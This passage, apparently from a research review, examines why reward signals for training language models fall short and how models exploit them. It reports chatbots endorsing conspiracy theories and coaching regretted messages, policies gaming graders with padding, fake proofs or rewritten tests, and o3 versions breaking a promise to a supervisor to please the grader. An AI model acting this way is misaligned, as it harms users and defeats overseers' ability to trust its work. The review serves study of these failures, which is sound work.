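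In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many soon regretted sending them, and some wrote that the message "wasn't me". A later rating would reflect this harm. In another group of about 50, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some ended relationships or lost money. Most still believed the theories afterwards, so they would probably have rated the advice highly even in hindsight.

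Among conversations that users rated at the time, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they may have missed users who changed their minds later.

### Training on real outcomes

*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to forecast events whose outcomes are already known. The model makes a prediction using only information available up to a chosen date, and is rewarded according to what happened. Developers don't have to wait for the outcome, which comes from outside the model.

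Advice is harder than forecasts to score against recorded outcomes. A forecast rarely changes the event, so one recorded outcome can score any number of new forecasts. But if a user followed a chatbot's advice and regretted it, the developer can't tell from the record what would have happened with different advice. To find out, the developer would have to release a new version of the chatbot, wait, and compare its users with a control group.

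In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 participants asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model as a control, while others used one personalised from earlier conversations or a survey. Several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Without the control group, the researchers could have wrongly attributed these changes to personalisation.

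An easier option is to ask raters about the long term directly. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had raters rank advice once by what the person seeking it would most want now, and again by how much it would help in the longer term. The second ranking addresses the problem of asking only about immediate appeal, but raters still have to predict the consequences.

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal et al., 2026) argues that developers should track how users' behaviour changes over time and use the results in alignment. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode that rewards outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a user's goals. They acknowledge that such outcomes are rare, noisy and hard to trace to particular answers. If someone asks a chatbot ten questions a day and reports at the end of a month that life has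 improved, training has to divide that one score among about 300 answers.

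## What theory says about closing the gap

A developer could combine all the methods described so far, collecting preference strengths, labels on single steps, grades for named qualities and reports of later consequences. The reward would still leave some things out, and the raters would still make mistakes. Several theorems cover rewards of this kind, but their assumptions and their implications for more detailed feedback differ greatly.

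### Qualities the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system that has to trade some qualities off against others. In one example, the system recommends online content, and its designers value the sum of four things: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

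Suppose the reward counts only revenue and engagement, which are the easiest to measure. The table shows how the system changes from an invented starting point with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimised | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
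| Fully optimised | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, while the true total rises and then falls below its starting point. Gao and colleagues' curves have the same shape, but here the whole loss is specification error, because every measurement is exact and nothing has to generalise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with the *sensitivity* of each quality, the value gained for each unit of the budget spent on it. If $U$ is the true total, $C$ the amount of budget used and $s_i$ the amount of quality $i$, the sensitivity is

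$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the example, the sensitivity equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for well-being, so moving resources towards revenue helps. When all four amounts reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and any further shift loses more than it gains.

If no quality can fall below zero, full optimisation gives a true total of 10 when the reward measures one quality, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. Each added measurement helps, but in this example the true total ends above its starting value of 16 only when the reward measures at least three qualities.

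Their main theorem is less encouraging, because it allows unmeasured qualities to fall much further. It assumes that gains in some qualities cannot keep making up for ever larger losses in others. Under this assumption, if the reward omits even one quality (say, one of 100) and that quality can fall far enough, full optimisation ends with value below any given level.

The theorem has two important limits. First, it describes optimisation carried to the end, but a developer who stopped at the second row of the table would get the best possible result. Second, it assumes that the qualities compete. If making an explanation clearer also makes it more accurate, rewarding clarity does not reduce accuracy.

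Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to use an incomplete reward safely. The designer rewards the qualities with the highest current sensitivities and updates the list as the sensitivities change. Small steps raise the true total, provided the system never sacrifices an unmeasured quality without gaining something in return. This gives some theoretical support to the methods of Rezaei and colleagues and Shao and colleagues, who add criteria to a rubric while the policy trains. But the proof assumes the designer knows which neglected quality matters most at each point, while those methods rely on a language model's guess.

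### When another measurement does harm

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in the workplace, where employees divide their effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder for the employee, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for instance, they may put less effort into teaching creative thinking. The best contract may then be a fixed wage, as long as employees put some effort into the unmeasured task without a bonus. If effort on one task instead makes the other easier, a bonus for one can improve both.

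*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to employment contracts and argues that both are unavoidably incomplete. A contract that covered every contingency would align the two parties perfectly, but nobody can write one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also connects reward design with the work of Holmström and Milgrom.

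Only part of the economic argument applies to language models. Employers who base bonuses on noisy measurements have to compensate employees for the risk to their pay, but developers owe a model no such compensation. The competition for effort still applies. A starting model already writes fairly short and relevant answers, much as an employee on a fixed wage does some unmeasured work. Rewarding the model for facts and disclaimers can make its answers longer, which fits what Mahmoud and colleagues saw after rubric training.

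The weight given to an added measurement can also do harm. Suppose a unit of accuracy is worth 1, a unit of good layout is worth 0.1, and the squares of the amounts of accuracy and layout can again total at most 100.

| Reward | Accuracy | Layout | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both, with the right weights | 9.95 | 1.0 | 10.05 |
| Both, with equal weights | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.8 |

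With the right weights, adding layout cannot make the result worse, because the system can still choose the old allocation. But the gain here is tiny, and equal weights do much more harm than leaving layout out. Setting the right weights requires knowing how much one improvement is worth compared with another, and Whitfill and Slocum's theorem on ordinal data concerns the same missing information.

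### Proxies that never mislead

Could a reward leave something out and still be completely safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards under the two functions. If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

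Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table uses their values and adds one proxy that counts only the kitchen.

| True value of attic, bedroom and kitchen | Proxy counts | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Attic | Yes: it ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | Kitchen | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | All three rooms equally | Yes: it ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

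In the first house, counting one more room makes the proxy safe. In the second, the proxy is safe when it counts only the kitchen but unsafe when it counts every room, because it wrongly gives the rooms equal weight.

The robot in these cases always cleans a definite set of rooms, whereas a language model gives each possible answer a probability. In the first house, the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom looked safe when the robot's choices were fixed, and it becomes hackable when they are probabilistic. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true score of 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every time, its proxy score rises to 1 and its true score falls to 1.

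Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy's probabilities can vary freely, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equal. The result still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the highest reward. It also holds under a KL penalty, because policies close to the starting model can still vary in every direction.

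A second theorem states that when the list of possible policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in some useful way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions, because the theorem fails if the policies' *visit counts*, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and none of these makes it both unhackable and usefully different from the true reward.

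The impossibility result sets a standard that no realistic feedback will meet, but it does not measure how far short a proxy falls. A proxy that reverses the ranking of two nearly identical policies fails the standard just as one that rewards lethal advice does. Replacing a vote with a rubric could remove 99% of the expected harm and still leave the proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. They recommend checking a trained policy before deploying it, whatever reward produced it.

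*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports a positive result on repairing flawed hand-written rewards. In traffic control, for instance, a reward for average speed can teach cars to block motorway on-ramps. The method trains a policy on the original reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, learns a correction to add to the reward, and repeats the process. On tests built to provoke reward hacking, it needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

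They also prove that, for a variant of the method, the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The proof covers small environments where the true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Feedback can therefore close the gap when the missing quality is one of those features and people's choices reflect what they want.

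### Raters who are consistently wrong

In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined what happens without that last assumption. People's behaviour depends on what they want and how well they pursue it, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Someone who skilfully pursues one goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses the actions that serve it worst.

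The same is true of ratings. Suppose a rater compares a frank answer with a flattering one.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The better answer | Frank | Flattering |
| The rater | Picks the better answer 90% of the time | Picks the worse answer 90% of the time |
| The labels | Frank wins 90% of the time | Frank wins 90% of the time |

An observer cannot tell the two worlds apart, no matter how many labels are collected. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simpler explanation doesn't solve this. Describing a rater whose judgment and values are both reversed takes hardly more information than describing the original. Some absurd explanations, such as a rater who wants exactly what she does and never makes mistakes, can be simpler than the truth. The observer therefore has to assume something about when people judge well.

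More detail from the same rater may not help. If she gives the frank answer 8 out of 10 and praises it in a comment in both worlds, the score and the comment are as ambiguous as her vote. A rater whose judgments are completely reversed is unrealistic, but a rater may be sound on most subjects and consistently mistake confidence for accuracy in medicine. Evidence with a known connection to the target can expose this error. Examples are an answer key and the outcome of the advice, which Liang and colleagues' method uses.

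Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how much misleading feedback costs. The paper's subtitle is "Why the Gap Always Wins". In its model, a share $\alpha$ of prompts is "hard". There are two possible worlds, whose true rewards differ only on the hard prompts. In one world, raters pick the better answer to a hard prompt with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, and in the other with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. On all other prompts, the labels are coin flips. If $\gamma$ is the average cost of using the best policy for the wrong world, Gaikwad proves that after $n$ queries the worst-case gap is at least

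$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

This lower bound does not support the subtitle, because it approaches zero as the number of queries grows, so the gap could still close completely. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound falls from $0.25\gamma$ with no queries to $0.17\gamma$ after 100 and $0.004\gamma$ after 1,000.

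A more basic problem with the model is that its formula for $\kappa$ treats each label on a hard prompt as evidence about which world is real, which works only if the labels differ between the worlds. Suppose a hard prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. In the first world A is better, and raters pick the better answer 60% of the time, so A wins 60% of comparisons. In the second world B is better, and raters pick the better answer 40% of the time, so A again wins 60%. The labels are therefore the same in both worlds, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

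In the special case of two answers per prompt, as in the simulation Gaikwad proposes, more queries therefore do not help. If mistakes are equally bad in both worlds, the worst-case gap stays at $\gamma/2$ or more however many labels the learner collects. The published bound is still true, but much too weak.

Gaikwad's proposed remedy fails for the same reason. It uses an "oracle" that identifies the hard prompts, so the learner can concentrate its queries there and take a majority vote. Gaikwad calculates that about 4,600 queries would reduce the gap to 1% of $\gamma$ at the values above. But A wins the majority vote in both worlds, so the learner would need to know whether the raters are reversed as well as where they might be. Experimental results might have revealed the problem, but the paper has none, only placeholders for the figures.

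Adding a third answer that is known to be bad would show whether raters' preferences were reversed, because they would choose it 40% of the time in the first world and 60% in the second. Ordinary labelling uses test questions with known answers for the same purpose. This works only if raters are as reliable on the real questions as on the test ones, and they are most likely to go wrong on questions without an answer key.

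### Rare errors and averaged rewards

Ordinary reward errors can cause trouble without being reversals. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) analyses the best policy under the usual objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. That policy weights an answer with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, so overrating the answer by $\delta$ multiplies its weight by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The paper shows that the loss from training on a proxy instead of the true reward grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with $1/\beta$.

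An invented example shows how much damage a rare error can do. A starting model writes three kinds of answer:

- ordinary answers (98%), with a true value and a proxy score of 0.5
- excellent answers (1%), with a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 0.9
- padded answers (1%), with a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 1

| Policy | Ordinary | Excellent | Padded | Average proxy score | Average true value |
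|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 96.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 32.6% | 18.1% | 49.3% | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.4% | 11.9% | 87.7% | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The proxy is almost exactly right on 99% of the starting model's answers, yet a model trained with a weak penalty pads its answers most of the time. More detailed feedback on ordinary answers would not change this result, but feedback that exposed the padding would change it almost completely.

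Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a formula that makes the same point. If $r^\star$ is the true reward and $\tilde r$ the proxy, the gain in true reward from the best policy under the proxy is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r^\star,\; \frac{e^{\tilde r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\tilde r/\beta}\right]}\right)$$

This is the covariance between an answer's true quality and the weight that training gives it, taken over the starting model's answers. When $\beta$ is small, a proxy's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of the result, as *Chasing the Tail* argued for rubrics.

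The formula needs only samples from the starting model, so developers can estimate the largest possible gain before training. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-*n* sampling came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Better algorithms could therefore achieve larger gains with an accurate reward, but with a flawed one they would also produce more padding.

Averaging several reward models can remove some errors. Suppose ten models score the answers in the example and only one of them overrates padding. The average score for padding falls from 1 to 0.1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the policy then writes excellent answers about 97% of the time, and the average true value is 0.98 instead of 0.12. If all ten overrate padding, the average true value stays at 0.12. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are unbiased, the policy's performance approaches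 that of a policy trained on the true reward as the number of models grows. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share.

When one judge marks all twenty criteria in a rubric, the twenty verdicts are not independent. A longer rubric will average out some of the mistakes if the judge misreads single criteria at random, but if it accepts vague statements whenever an answer sounds expert, that error will appear in every verdict. Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and Mahmoud and colleagues found similar mistakes in both of their training judges.

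### Answers with equal scores

The Proxy Compression Hypothesis of Wang and colleagues starts from a different flaw, a reward that gives the same score to good and bad answers. Suppose a model facing a hard maths problem writes a valid proof 1% of the time, writes a convincing fake 9% of the time and otherwise admits that it cannot solve the problem. A grader gives both kinds of proof 1 point and the admission 0.

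Under the usual objective, strong training nearly eliminates the admissions. Valid proofs and fakes score equally, so they keep their original ratio, and the policy ends up writing valid proofs 10% of the time and fakes 90%. Fakes dominate because they were easier for the starting model to write and training removed the honest alternative. Real training runs can depart from this idealised result because they reinforce only the answers the policy produces.

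More detailed scoring can help a great deal in this case. If a check on each step lowers the fake's score to 0, strong training leaves almost only valid proofs. But if the finer score ranks the fake above the valid proof, even by a little, it is worse than not distinguishing them at all. For example, if it gives the fake an extra 0.1 for neat presentation, then at $\beta = 0.05$ the share of valid proofs falls from 10% to 1.5%.

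Wang and colleagues sort reward hacks by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in the reasoning, the evaluator's biases, or the environment, for example by rewriting the tests. They expect more capable policies to move from surface features towards the environment. Finer scoring addresses length and shortcuts more directly than it does a policy that can edit its own tests. The hypothesis is hard to test because compression, strong optimisation and mutual adaptation could between them explain almost any failure.

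### Learning what the grader wants

Even if a grader made no mistakes in training, a model could earn full marks either by trying to do what its users want or by working out what the grader rewards. Models of both kinds would behave identically until what the grader rewarded differed from what users wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking* and presents a way to measure it.

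Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

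| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, though the trend varied between tests. Behaviour changed little when the documents contrasted two other authorities and did not mention the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents. In another experiment, the shift towards the grader's preference in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b grew from 33 points before the model was trained to reward-hack to 86 points afterwards.

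These results don't show how the released o3 behaves, since OpenAI gave that model safety training. But they identify a generalisation error that better labels may not fix. Højmark and colleagues argue that training on a wider range of tasks may not be enough either, because a competent reward-seeker can score as well as an aligned model on the added tasks.

More diverse training might even make the problem worse. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to propose that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. Such measurements could help test arguments about which traits spread and why.

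To see the reasoning behind the proposal about diversity, suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 chances to be useful if there are 10 environments, but only 10 if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can be useful in all 10,000 attempts either way.

Trying to do what users want is as much a general strategy as reward-seeking, so variety in the training environments doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking. Grader mistakes do favour it, because if graders reward cheating in 2% of environments, a reward-seeker gets more reward there than an honest model. More accurate feedback would reduce that advantage. If graders made no mistakes, both strategies would get the same reward, and the outcome would depend on which one the model was more inclined to use from the start.

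It is also unclear how common the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate Højmark and colleagues' finding on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The replication was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so it does not refute the original result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards does not always produce reward-seeking.
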